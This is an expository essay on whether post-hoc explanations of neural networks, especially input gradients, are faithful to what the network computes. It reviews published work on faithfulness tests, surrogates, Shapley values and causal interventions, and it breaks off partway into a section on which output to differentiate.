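# Faithfulness in explanations of deep networks, and the gradient as a causal account of inputs

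## What it means for an explanation to be faithful to a network

A neural network classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a loan applicant's record, and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. The input arrives as a list of numbers called features: the brightness of each pixel, say, or the applicant's income, age and debts. Successive layers of arithmetic combine these numbers with the network's weights, which training has fixed beforehand, and produce one raw score per class, the *logit*. A final step, the *softmax*, turns the logits z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities that sum to one:

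pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

Three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0, for example, get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Anyone who has the weights can repeat this arithmetic, but it is too long and tangled to follow. People who rely on a network, or who have to answer for its decisions, therefore want a shorter account of why a given input led to a given output. A *post-hoc explanation* is such an account, produced after training and without changing the network.

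Some post-hoc explanations are *surrogates*, simpler models fitted to reproduce the network's outputs. Others are *feature attributions*, which score each input feature's influence on an output. For an image, a *saliency map* displays these scores, one per pixel. The popular method LIME has elements of both. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) describes it as fitting a linear regression to the network's behaviour in a neighbourhood of one input and using the coefficients as the scores. The *input gradient*, which needs no fitting, is the vector of partial derivatives of one chosen output with respect to every input feature, so each score measures how the output responds to a slight change in that feature with the others held fixed.

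An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it accurately describes what the network computes. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) reviews more than 110 explanation methods for language-processing networks and finds no agreed formal definition of faithfulness. Researchers tend to define it by whichever test they run, and the tests often disagree.

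### Faithful and plausible

People most often confuse faithfulness with *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that this confusion is dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. The judge takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning and acts on it. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst kind, since an unconvincing one would at least have put the judge on guard.

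An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, and the reverse is also possible, as two extreme cases from Lyu and colleagues show. A printout of all the weights is perfectly faithful but convinces nobody. If one instead asked people which features they would have used and presented their answer as the explanation, it would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the network. An implausible explanation is therefore hard to interpret. If an attribution for a film review puts most of its weight on "the" and "a" and little on "awesome", inspecting it more closely will not show whether the attribution is wrong or the network really does depend on "the" and "a", perhaps because of some accident in the training data.

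Showing that an explanation helps people does not establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that shows a heat map over the words of a text. When the model's answer is correct, the map highlights random content words; when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon trust the answers that come with sensible-looking maps, and their decisions improve. But every map is false because the highlighted words are random, so users learn when the model is likely to be correct without learning how it reached any answer.

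Jacovi and Goldberg draw rules for evaluation from cases like this. Researchers should state which property they are measuring. They should not test faithfulness by asking people to rate explanations, since people who know how the model works would not need an explanation, and others can only judge whether it looks right. They also should not score explanations against human-provided gold labels, because those labels record what a model *should* do, and a faithful method has to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. If the snow behind the wolf caused the output, a saliency map that highlights the wolf's fur is no more faithful than one that highlights the snow.

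### Outputs, function, computation

An explanation meant to match the network rather than the reader's expectations could match at least three things: the network's outputs on the data at hand, its outputs on every possible input, or the steps by which it gets from input to output.

A toy example shows the difference between the first two. Suppose one network computes f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, another computes g(x₁, x₂) = x₂, and the two features are equal in every example collected. On the input (3, 3) both networks return 3, and no amount of such data will distinguish them. If we change the first feature to 5 and leave the second at 3, f returns 5 while g still returns 3. A linear surrogate fitted to the outputs of f on the collected data has the same problem. Any mixture a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂ fits with zero error, so the surrogate may be x₂, which agrees with f on all the data but is false as an account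 of f. The input gradient is (1, 0) for f and (0, 1) for g, even at the observed inputs, because a derivative depends on what the function does just off the line where the data lie.

*Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) gives an example in which a surrogate hides a model's bias. A credit score correlates closely with income, and most members of one ethnic group in the data have low incomes. A model trained on these data may learn to give everyone in the group a low score. A surrogate that uses income alone can still approximate the model well, and anyone who reads it will conclude that the model ignores ethnicity. The model and surrogate would disagree most about well-paid members of the group, but the data contain few of them. Potyka and colleagues add that drawing the surrogate's test cases from the data distribution makes the problem worse. Whether an explainer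 should go beyond inputs that occur in the data is contested, but here the rare or unrealistic inputs are the ones that would expose the bias.

A surrogate that fits well can hide a dependence that exists, as in the credit case, or suggest one that doesn't. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Most models of reoffending depend on age and criminal history and don't explicitly use race, but both factors correlate with race in the data. A surrogate could therefore predict arrest from race fairly accurately. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model of COMPAS that included race and accused COMPAS of depending on it. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may well not depend on race beyond those correlations.

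Matching the function on every input would rule out both mistakes, but it would not establish how the network does the calculation. Two networks can agree on every input and still use different internal steps. For example, one might pass x₁ straight through to the output, while another first computes x₁ + x₂ and then subtracts x₂. Lyu and colleagues make the same point with sorting algorithms, which all return the same sorted list by quite different methods.

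Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find the algorithms that a network has learned in training. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish two kinds of faithfulness for its explanations in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. An explanation is *behaviourally faithful* if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's, meaning that the activations it predicts at each layer are close to the model's actual activations over some distribution of data. They argue that an explanation that doesn't meet this second standard may be no better than a "just-so story" that happens to fit the behaviour.

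The words "over some distribution of data" matter more than they seem to. In the thermometer example, suppose each network has one hidden unit, which copies x₁ in f and x₂ in g. The two hidden units hold the same number on every example in the data, so an account of g would match f layer by layer and pass as an explanatorily faithful account of f if tested only on those examples. Checking the inside of a network therefore doesn't remove the need for inputs on which correlated features differ.

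The input gradient depends only on the function near one input, so it can reveal that a surrogate merely fits the data. But it is the same, (1, 0), for the direct network and the one that adds x₂ and then subtracts it, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

### What the usual tests assume

Jacovi and Goldberg examined how researchers tested faithfulness and identified three assumptions behind the tests. They described these assumptions without endorsing them.

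The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter used this argument against attention maps, which show how much weight a language network places on each word. They trained models to mimic the original model's predictions while producing different maps. The assumption also implies that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's own. When the explanation is itself a model, called a surrogate, researchers can measure how often it reproduces the original model's decisions. For other explanations, they have asked people to guess the model's output from the input and the explanation.

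The thermometer networks are a problem for this assumption. If "the same predictions" means the same on the collected data, f and g count as one model, and the gradient fails the test because it gives them different explanations, even though the difference between them is real. If the phrase means the same on every input, the gradient passes automatically, because functions that agree everywhere have the same derivatives. But then the sorting algorithms are a counterexample, and Lyu and colleagues reject the requirement for that reason.

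Under the *prediction assumption*, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation is then suspect if it changes a great deal between two nearly identical inputs with nearly identical outputs. One test adds a constant shift to the inputs and checks whether the explanation changes while the decision stays the same. Potyka and colleagues think that people apply this standard too freely. Neural networks can behave very erratically under small discrete changes to an input, and a faithful explanation should reflect that. Its scores should have to be stable only where the network itself is stable.

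The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Every heat map relies on this assumption. It leads to erasure tests, in which deleting the words or pixels with the highest scores should change the decision and deleting those with the lowest should not. If deleting the highest-scored words doesn't change the decision, that counts against the map, though deletion can also produce inputs so odd that the output changes for that reason alone.

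Even in very simple models, words may not contribute to a prediction independently. Camburu describes a rule for scoring film reviews that returns 0.9 if the text contains "very good"; otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice"; otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good"; and otherwise 0. The review "The movie was good, it was actually nice" scores 0.7, but two explanation methods disagree about which words were responsible. One reasonable method names only "nice", because that word alone is enough for 0.7. Another uses Shapley values, from game theory, which add the words in every possible order and average the change each one makes. "Nice" raises the score by 0.7 if it comes before "good" and by 0.1 if it comes after, an average of 0.4. "Good" raises it by 0.6 if it comes before "nice" and by nothing if it comes after, an average of 0.3. The second method therefore gives "good" three-quarters as much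 credit as "nice", even though the rule returned its score before reaching the check for "good".

Both answers are correct. One identifies which words were enough to produce the output, and the other measures how the output changes, on average, as words are added and removed. They differ even when the model is fully known, which suggests that some disagreements about faithfulness are about which question the scores are meant to answer. Anyone publishing an attribution should state which question it answers.

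All of these tests check only necessary conditions, so an explanation that passes every one may still be false. Lyu and colleagues make this point about tests built on axioms. Passing many of the tests is still a reason for more confidence in an explanation.

### Degrees of faithfulness

Papers showing that some method "is not faithful" had become common by 2020, because one counterexample is enough to fail a method and counterexamples are easy to find. Jacovi and Goldberg think this approach is unproductive, because an explanation is shorter than the model it explains, so it loses information and will always differ from the model on some inputs. They would rather know when a method is faithful *enough* to be useful. A method might do well for film reviews and badly for question answering, or be reliable only in some regions of the input space.

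Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two measures of faithfulness. *Consistency* is the probability that a random input with the same explanation as the original input also gets the same predicted class. *Sufficiency* is the probability that a random input to which the original explanation applies gets the same class, even if the method would have explained that input differently. For example, if "contains a zebra" is the reason for labelling one photograph savannah, other photographs with zebras should get that label too, including those where the method would have given a baobab tree as the reason. Both measures depend on the distribution of inputs. If an explanation of an animal recogniser ignores marsupials, it may score well in North America and poorly in Australia, even though the recogniser and the explanation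 are the same in both places.

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) reports something close to a sufficiency test on three credit data sets. It applies explanations of positive predictions to the test set as if they were rules, then counts the false positives, which are cases that fit the explanation but that the model predicts as negative. LIME had a false positive rate of 19.78% on the FICO data, 15.71% on German Credit and 3.33% on a loan data set. Every other method in the comparison scored zero. LIME's sixfold spread across three fairly similar tasks is a decent argument for grading faithfulness by degree rather than giving a single verdict. But the zeros show only that explanation and model agreed on the test set, and the income-only surrogate might also have agreed with the model there.

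Gradients perhaps deserve a better rating than they get in this framework. Dasgupta and colleagues note that a gradient determines a function only up to an additive constant, so two inputs can share a gradient and belong to different classes. In a linear model, for example, the gradient is exactly right but the same for every input, so nobody could recover the predicted class from it. Low consistency here means that the gradient doesn't include the level of the output.

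### Rudin's objection

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin would stop explaining opaque models and instead use models that people can read directly. Rudin argues that "explanations must be wrong", because an explanation that reproduced everything the model computes would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is inaccurate somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a user who can't tell which cases fall in the other 10% has no good reason to trust it in any particular case.

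This is a strong argument against surrogates, which stand in for the model, but a weaker one against explanations that make a smaller claim. The statement that an output rises by 0.2 per unit of x₁ near this input can be exactly true while omitting nearly everything else. Rudin also objects that explanations may omit so much that they explain nothing, and this objection applies directly to partial explanations. Her paper shows two essentially identical saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the image the network uses as evidence, but not how it uses them. Readers can't see this problem when a paper prints only the map for the correct class.

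Using an interpretable model instead often sacrifices less accuracy than people expect. Rudin compares COMPAS, which has 130 or more factors, with a list of three rules found by a learning algorithm. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of true and false positives. Rudin suggests a possible legal mandate that would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

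Jacovi and Goldberg answer that "inherently interpretable" is itself a claim, and that such a model's explanations should face the same tests as any others. Results on neural networks support them. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) lists several papers that found attention weights unfaithful, though researchers had once taken them for a built-in explanation. ProtoPNet is an image network designed to classify a picture by comparing it with prototypes, which are typical pieces of training images. Rudin recommends this kind of case-based reasoning for complex domains. ProtoPNet's explanations point to small patches, but when *Keep the Faith* (2023) approximated the Shapley values for the same network, it found that the prototypes drew on most of the image. For networks that work on graphs, *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) found, in what it calls preliminary results,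 that the faithfulness of built-in explanations varied greatly from one data set to another. It suggests this may be because the explanation is true of the prototypes by construction but loses that guarantee when it is translated back to the nodes and edges of the input.

Even in a decision tree, the textbook example of a readable model, the path an input takes can contain any number of conditions that the prediction didn't need, and a person reading the tree will usually fail to spot them (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2023, *No silver bullet*). This is a lesser fault than ProtoPNet's, because the tree did check every condition on the path.

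The reply therefore barely weakens Rudin's argument where a short list of rules performs as well as the black box. The rules are then both the explanation and the computation, so it is hard to justify using a more complicated model and explaining it afterwards. Such a list is rarely available for images and free text, and if a network is built to produce its own explanations, we still need evidence that they are true.

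## Why the gradient measures the causal effect of an input

A feature caused part of an output if the output would have been different had the feature been different. Such claims are usually hard to check, because nobody can rerun a patient's illness or last year's economy with one thing changed. They are much easier to check for a trained network, because anyone who has the weights can run it on an input, change one feature, run it again and compare the two outputs. The gradient with respect to that feature is the change in the output per unit change in the feature, in the limit as the change in the feature approaches zero.

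### The network as a causal model

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that sets its value from the values of other variables. An *intervention* replaces one variable's rule with a constant and leaves the other rules unchanged. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) build their theory of interpretability on this definition in *Causal Abstraction*. They point out that researchers can measure and change a network's variables "with perfect precision and accuracy", which they can't do with weather, brains or economies.

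In a feedforward network, numbers pass from layer to layer without looping back. Such a network has the form of a causal model because each unit is a known function of earlier units. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) writes a small one as H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂), where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are hidden layers, and Y is the output. Nothing in the network is random, so the same input and intervention always produce the same output.

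Here is a network small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs and two hidden units, and ReLU(z) means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 1)

f = h₁ − h₂

At the input (1, 0.5), h₁ is 1.5, h₂ is 0 and the output is 1.5. We can intervene on any variable. Setting h₁ to 0 changes the output to 0, and setting h₂ to 1 while leaving h₁ at 1.5 changes the output to 0.5.

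A feature attribution concerns interventions on the inputs only, so we can leave the hidden units out of the description. Substituting their rules into the last line gives f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − 1). *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) proves that the same substitution, layer by layer, reduces any feedforward network to a causal model with only inputs and outputs.

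No unit in such a network feeds into an input, so setting x₁ doesn't change x₂, however closely the two are correlated in the training data. An intervention can therefore separate the effects of correlated features when a surrogate fitted to the data can't. Recurrent networks that take their own output as the next input are an exception, because changing an early input alters later ones. In both kinds of network, the intervention is on the number the network receives, not on the quantity it represents. Raising the income entered in a loan application shows how the network responds to that number, but not what else would change if the applicant earned more.

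### From an intervention to a derivative

Let u be the input we want to explain. Chattopadhyay and colleagues define the *individual causal effect* of setting feature i to the value α as the output after the intervention minus the output without it:

ICE(xᵢ = α) = f(u₁, …, α, …, uₙ) − f(u₁, …, uᵢ, …, uₙ)

The effect is "individual" because it is specific to this one input. In the example, setting x₁ to 1.1 raises h₁ to 2.2 − 0.5 = 1.7 and leaves h₂ at 0. The output is 1.7, so the individual causal effect is 0.2.

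That figure depends on how far we moved x₁, so we divide by the size of the change: 0.2 / 0.1 = 2. Now write α as uᵢ + ε and let ε go to zero:

lim ICE(xᵢ = uᵢ + ε) / ε = lim [f(u₁, …, uᵢ + ε, …, uₙ) − f(u)] / ε = ∂f/∂xᵢ (u)

The last equality is the definition of a partial derivative. Setting x₂ to 0.6 gives an output of 1.4, a change of −0.1, or −1 per unit. The input gradient at (1, 0.5) is therefore (2, −1), obtained without fitting a surrogate or drawing samples.

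In this network, the ratio for x₁ is exactly 2 for any change that keeps x₁ above 0.25, because the first hidden unit stays on and the function is a straight line there. At x₁ = 0.25, where the unit switches off, the slope is 2 for an increase and 0 for a decrease, so no derivative exists. ReLU networks have many such kinks, but they take up none of the volume of the input space, and few inputs land exactly on one. The larger practical problem is that a big enough change crosses a kink, and the ratio is then no longer 2.

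Away from the kinks, the effects of small changes to several features also add up. Moving to (1.1, 0.6) should raise the output by 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, to 1.6, which is what the network returns.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful, relative to a stated family of interventions and a stated tolerance, if its scores predict the interventions' effects to within that tolerance and training has prepared the model for the altered inputs. The gradient meets the first condition for small changes to an input, since its error per unit of change stays within any positive tolerance if the changes are small enough. It can't establish the second condition, because a derivative exists whether or not the network has ever seen similar inputs.

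*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) tested whether gradients agree with interventions that are not especially small. The researchers moved each of a transformer's inputs by one standard deviation, averaged the effect on the predictions and compared the results with gradient-based scores. The two were highly correlated on both linear and nonlinear data, and more so on linear data. The paper attributes the closer match to the model having learned the causal structure better there. A simpler explanation may be enough: the closer a function is to linear, the less the slope measured over a step depends on the step's size. A high correlation also shows only that the two measures rise and fall together, not that the gradient gives the right size of effect.

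Early work used gradients as explanations without much of this causal vocabulary. Baehrens and colleagues proposed scoring features by their partial derivatives in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2010). Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied the idea to image networks in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), one of the first papers on saliency maps.

### All the derivatives in one pass

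Finding the gradient by intervening takes one extra run of the network for each feature. This is practical with two features, but a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Backpropagation computes every partial derivative of one output with one forward pass and one backward pass.

Backpropagation computes the gradient with the chain rule, starting from the output. In the example, f changes by 1 per unit of h₁ and by −1 per unit of h₂. The first hidden unit is on, so h₁ changes by 2 per unit of x₁ and by −1 per unit of x₂. The second is off, so h₂ doesn't change with either input. Multiplying along each path and adding the products gives 1 × 2 + (−1) × 0 = 2 for x₁ and 1 × (−1) + (−1) × 0 = −1 for x₂, the same values that the interventions gave.

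The saving matters even more when researchers study the inside of a network. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that testing components by intervention takes one run per component, and that a complete account of n components takes 2ⁿ runs because components can interact. Researchers therefore often use gradients to find promising components and then intervene only on those, as the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes. *Matryoshka attribution* warns that gradients can approximate causal effects unreliably. This is consistent with the derivation above, because the interventions it discusses replace a component's whole activation with one from another input, which is seldom a small change.

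### The function and the route through it

Suppose we rebuild the example with three hidden units. Two of them compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂/2), the third computes ReLU(x₂ − 1) as before, and the output is the sum of the first two minus the third. The two copies add up to ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), so the new network returns the same output as the old one on every input. Its gradient at (1, 0.5) is also the same, since each copy contributes (1, −0.5).

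However, we can tell the two networks apart by intervening on a hidden unit. If we set the first hidden unit to 0, the original network's output falls from 1.5 to 0. The rebuilt network's output falls only to 0.75, because the second copy still contributes.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs. They require an attribution method to give the same scores for any two such networks, a property they call *implementation invariance*. Gradients have this property because functions that agree everywhere have the same derivatives. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) uses this fact to prove that a newer method has it too.

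DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two well-known methods, lack the property. They also pass scores back through the layers, but they use finite differences from a reference input instead of derivatives. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the chain rule doesn't hold in general for finite differences, so the scores can depend on how the network implements its function. They consider this a serious fault because a network with more weights than it needs may reach the same function with different settings, depending on where training started, and they think the explanation shouldn't change with the starting point.

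Srinivas (2021), in *Gradient-based Methods for Deep Model Interpretability*, describes gradients as encoding local behaviour while being "agnostic" to the architecture. Whether this is an advantage depends on what one wants to explain. Geiger and colleagues note that any input–output behaviour fits a causal model with just two variables, an input and an output. They criticise LIME because matching behaviour reveals nothing about the structure in between, and their criticism applies equally to the input gradient. The gradient is enough to show how a loan score responds to income, but not whether the network first computes a ratio of debt to income and then uses it. Testing that requires intervening on the hidden units.

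### What Potyka, Yin and Toni prove

Potyka and colleagues start from a definition of faithful feature scores, rather than from interventions, and work out which methods meet that definition. They assume that the classifier is differentiable and that its features can vary continuously, and they explain the probability of a class.

Their definition of *local qualitative faithfulness* requires the sign of a score to be correct near the input. If a feature's score is positive, there must be some distance ε within which any increase in the feature raises the probability and any decrease lowers it. A negative score means the reverse. The method is *globally* faithful if the same holds for changes of any size. A *strongly* faithful method must also give a score of zero only where changing the feature makes no difference.

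They prove that the gradient is locally faithful for every differentiable classifier. It is globally faithful if the classifier is monotonic, meaning that each feature only ever pushes a class's probability in one direction. Many classifiers are not, and for those the global version can be impossible. Their counterexample has one feature, x, which measures how far an observation lies from normal:

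C(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x²))

This is the logistic function applied to x squared, and an anomaly detector might use it to flag any x for which C(x) is above 0.7. At x = −0.5 the probability is about 0.56. Raising x to 0 lowers it to 0.5, but raising x to 1 lifts it to about 0.73. No single score at −0.5 can be right for both changes, because it would have to be negative for the first and positive for the second. The closer x is to 0, the smaller the region in which the score's sign is reliable. At 0 itself the gradient is zero, even though the classifier doesn't ignore x. Potyka and colleagues expect this shape to be common. For example, low and high blood pressure can both be signs of ill health.

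They then prove a partial converse. If a locally faithful method gives a feature a positive score, the partial derivative can't be negative, and if it gives a negative score, the derivative can't be positive. They conclude that every such method is "qualitatively equivalent" to the gradient, which is slightly more than they prove. If x³ replaces x² in the example, the function rises through 0, so a positive score there is correct, but the derivative there is zero. A method that gave every feature a score of zero would also satisfy the basic definition, which restricts only positive and negative scores. The result does rule out any method that gives a feature a score with the opposite sign to its partial derivative.

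Their result about the size of the scores is stronger. A method is *locally quantitatively faithful* if its scores s satisfy

C(x + h) = C(x) + h₁s₁ + … + hₖsₖ + e(h)

where h is the vector of changes to the features and the error e(h) shrinks faster than h itself, so that e(h)/‖h‖ goes to zero. It isn't enough for the error just to go to zero, because for a continuous function that happens with any scores at all. With the stricter condition, only the gradient qualifies. The proof is short. Suppose the scores s and the gradient g both qualify, and change feature i by h. The two predictions differ by h(gᵢ − sᵢ), which must equal the difference between the two errors. Dividing by h leaves gᵢ − sᵢ on one side and something that goes to zero on the other, so gᵢ = sᵢ.

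In the anomaly detector, the derivative at x = −0.5 is about −0.246. Suppose a rival method gives a score of −0.2. If we raise x by 0.1, the probability falls by 0.0223. The gradient's prediction is off by 0.0024 and the rival's by 0.0023, so the rival is very slightly more accurate. If we raise x by only 0.01, the gradient's prediction is off by 0.000023 and the rival's by 0.00044, about nineteen times as much. The theorem guarantees that the gradient is more accurate than any other score when the change is small enough, but it doesn't specify how small.

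Potyka and colleagues add that the gradient's error becomes negligible next to that of any other method. With several features, this holds only for changes on which the two methods make different predictions. If they disagree only about the effect of income, they will do equally well when only age changes.

There is little to dispute in the mathematics, since the quantitative definition is almost word for word the textbook definition of a derivative. But people can reject the definition itself. Someone who wants the scores to account for the whole difference between this applicant and a typical one wants something other than a slope, and the theorem is no reason for them to accept a slope instead.

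### Experiments with known and unknown weights

Potyka and colleagues compared gradients with LIME, SHAP and SILO. SHAP estimates Shapley values. SILO fits a local linear model, as LIME does, but uses a random forest to choose and weight nearby training examples. The researchers trained classifiers for the comparison on three medical and financial data sets: 768 diabetes records with 8 features, 1,372 banknotes described by measurements of their images, and 569 breast tumours with 30 features.

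The first classifier was logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and applies the logistic function. Its weights give the true sign and order of the features' effects. The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation to compare each method's ranking of the features with the ranking by weight. The correlation is 1 when the two rankings are the same and around 0 when they are unrelated.

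The second was a multilayer perceptron, an ordinary feedforward network, with five hidden layers of eight units each. Nobody knows the right answer for such a network, so the researchers measured agreement with the gradient. They estimated the gradient by intervening on each feature, moving it slightly up and slightly down, and dividing the difference in output by the distance between the two feature values.

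| Classifier | Data | LIME | SILO | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Diabetes | 0.976 | 0.989 | 0.166 |
| Logistic regression | Banknotes | 1.000 | 0.975 | −0.073 |
| Logistic regression | Breast tumours | 0.986 | 0.378 | 0.272 |
| Perceptron | Diabetes | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.256 |
| Perceptron | Banknotes | 0.837 | 0.640 | 0.260 |
| Perceptron | Breast tumours | 0.938 | 0.293 | 0.297 |

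The gradient scored a perfect 1.000 on all three logistic regressions because each partial derivative is the feature's weight times a positive number that all the features share. LIME also did well on all three, with small errors in the order of features whose weights were close. SILO made worse mistakes on the tumour data. For the first tumour in the test set, it gave the "worst radius" feature a score of −0.583, although the feature's weight is +2.260.

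Potyka and colleagues seem too harsh in concluding from the low correlations that SHAP doesn't capture the classifier's behaviour at all. For a linear model with independent features, a Shapley value is the weight multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its average, so a feature with a large positive weight gets a negative score whenever its value is below average. In the first diabetes record, body mass index has a weight of 2.855 and a SHAP score of −0.006, as one would expect if that patient's index was very slightly below average. SHAP may be a poor guide to the weights and still give a reasonable account of how this patient differs from the average one.

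The researchers acknowledge that the perceptron results are harder to interpret, because agreement with the gradient is evidence of faithfulness only to someone who already accepts the gradient as the standard. Whether to accept that standard is, they say, a philosophical question. They would still choose the gradient for continuous data, partly because it involves no random sampling and is fast to compute. On the perceptrons, it took about 0.3 milliseconds per explanation, compared with 10 to 33 for LIME and 178 to 3,168 for SHAP. For discrete features such as words, they see LIME as the natural extension of the gradient.

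### The objection that gradients ignore the other inputs

Chattopadhyay and colleagues deny that gradients capture causal influence, although their own definition of an individual effect leads directly to the derivative. They accept that a gradient shows how much the output would change if someone perturbed an input. But they object that the result depends on the values of the other inputs at that point, and that this can hide a feature's real importance.

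Their example is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (5, 1000). The partial derivatives are 1000 for x₁ and 5 for x₂, which suggests that x₁ matters far more. They write that x₂ actually contributes more to the output of 5000.

It is hard to find an intervention that shows x₂ to be the stronger cause. Adding 1 to x₁ raises the output by 1000 and adding 1 to x₂ raises it by 5, as the gradient predicts. Increasing either one by 1% raises the output by 50, and setting either one to zero removes all 5000. The example does show that gradients depend on units, since a step of 1 is a fifth of x₁ and a thousandth of x₂. This matters when comparing the scores of features measured on different scales.

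Their alternative is to average over the other inputs. The *average causal effect* of setting xᵢ to α is

ACE(xᵢ = α) = E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline

The notation do(xᵢ = α) stands for an intervention, and E for an average over the values that the other inputs take in the data. To compute the first term directly, one would set xᵢ to α in every training example, run the network on all of them and average the outputs. The baseline is the average of this quantity over all the values xᵢ might take, which are treated as equally likely unless prior knowledge suggests another distribution. The method assumes that the inputs don't cause one another, although they may share a common cause, so setting one leaves the distribution of the rest unchanged.

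Running the network on the whole data set for every value of α is slow, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues approximate the network with a second-order expansion around the average input. This requires only the means and covariances of the features and the network's second derivatives. They then fit a polynomial to the results to calculate the effect at any α.

In the two-unit network, suppose that x₁ and x₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Setting x₁ to 1 gives an average output of 1.5. The baseline is about 0.58, so the average causal effect is about 0.92. Setting x₂ to 0.5 gives an average output of about 0.56, an effect of about −0.02. The gradient at (1, 0.5) was (2, −1). The two measures differ greatly for x₂, but both are correct. Fixing x₂ at 0.5, the middle of its range, changes the average output little, while moving x₂ slightly from 0.5 with x₁ held at 1 changes the output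 by the same amount in the opposite direction.

The average causal effect is thus similar to a Shapley value. For a linear model, it is the weight times the distance between α and the middle of the feature's range. It would probably have done as badly as SHAP when Potyka and colleagues tested explanations against the weights, and for the same reason.

Averaging can also hide effects. Take f = x₁x₂ again, but let x₂ be −1 in half of the data and 1 in the other half. The average output is 0 for any value of x₁, so the average causal effect of x₁ is 0 everywhere. Yet a unit increase in x₁ always changes the output by 1, raising it when x₂ is 1 and lowering it when x₂ is −1. Similarly, a drug that helps half of its patients and harms the rest by the same amount has an average effect of 0. Interactions can mislead someone who looks at only one input, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out,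 and they can also mislead someone who looks only at the average.

The average does show a feature's effect across its whole range. On the Iris data set, a standard collection of flower measurements, Chattopadhyay and colleagues plot the average causal effect of each measurement on each species. The plots show that small petals favour one species and large petals another, which a single gradient can't reveal.

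They also report an experiment with a small recurrent network that classified sequences of numbers, in which only the first three numbers carried information about the label. Replacing the first number with random noise changed 1,956 of a million predictions, replacing the second changed 9, and replacing the third changed none. Their method correctly gave the third number a score of zero, while integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference input, gave it a positive score. This is decent evidence for their method over integrated gradients on that network. It isn't evidence against the plain gradient, which they didn't include in the comparison and which is always zero for an input that the function ignores.

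The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether an attribution should measure an individual effect or an average one. The claim that gradients fail to capture causal influence goes too far, because both are causal effects. An applicant who wants to know how the network would respond to a slightly higher income on this application needs the individual effect. A regulator who wants to know how the bank's network treats income in general needs an average, and has to specify which applicants to average over. Asiaee makes a similar point about experiments on hidden units, where changing how often each unit is swapped changes the claim being tested.

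The two kinds of effect also meet in the mathematics. For a well-behaved function, the slope of the average output as α changes is equal to the average of the individual slopes:

d/dα E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] = E[∂f/∂xᵢ at xᵢ = α]

The regulator can therefore set income to α in every application, compute the gradient for each one and average the results. Keeping the individual gradients as well would show whether opposite effects cancel out in the average, as they do in the drug example.

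## Choosing which output to differentiate

A classifier has a logit and a probability for each class, and each of these numbers has its own input gradient. People who publish saliency maps often don't state which one they differentiated. The choice matters because a feature can raise a class's logit while lowering that class's probability.

### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, start from a simple property of the softmax. Take any function g of the input and add it to every logit. The new probability of class i is

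exp(zᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + g) = exp(g) exp(zᵢ) / (exp(g) Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) = pᵢ

Adding the same function g of the input to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged on every input, because the factor exp(g) cancels. But it changes the gradient of logit i from ∇zᵢ to ∇zᵢ + ∇g. For any vector v and input u, a linear g with slopes v − ∇zᵢ(u) makes the new gradient equal v at u.

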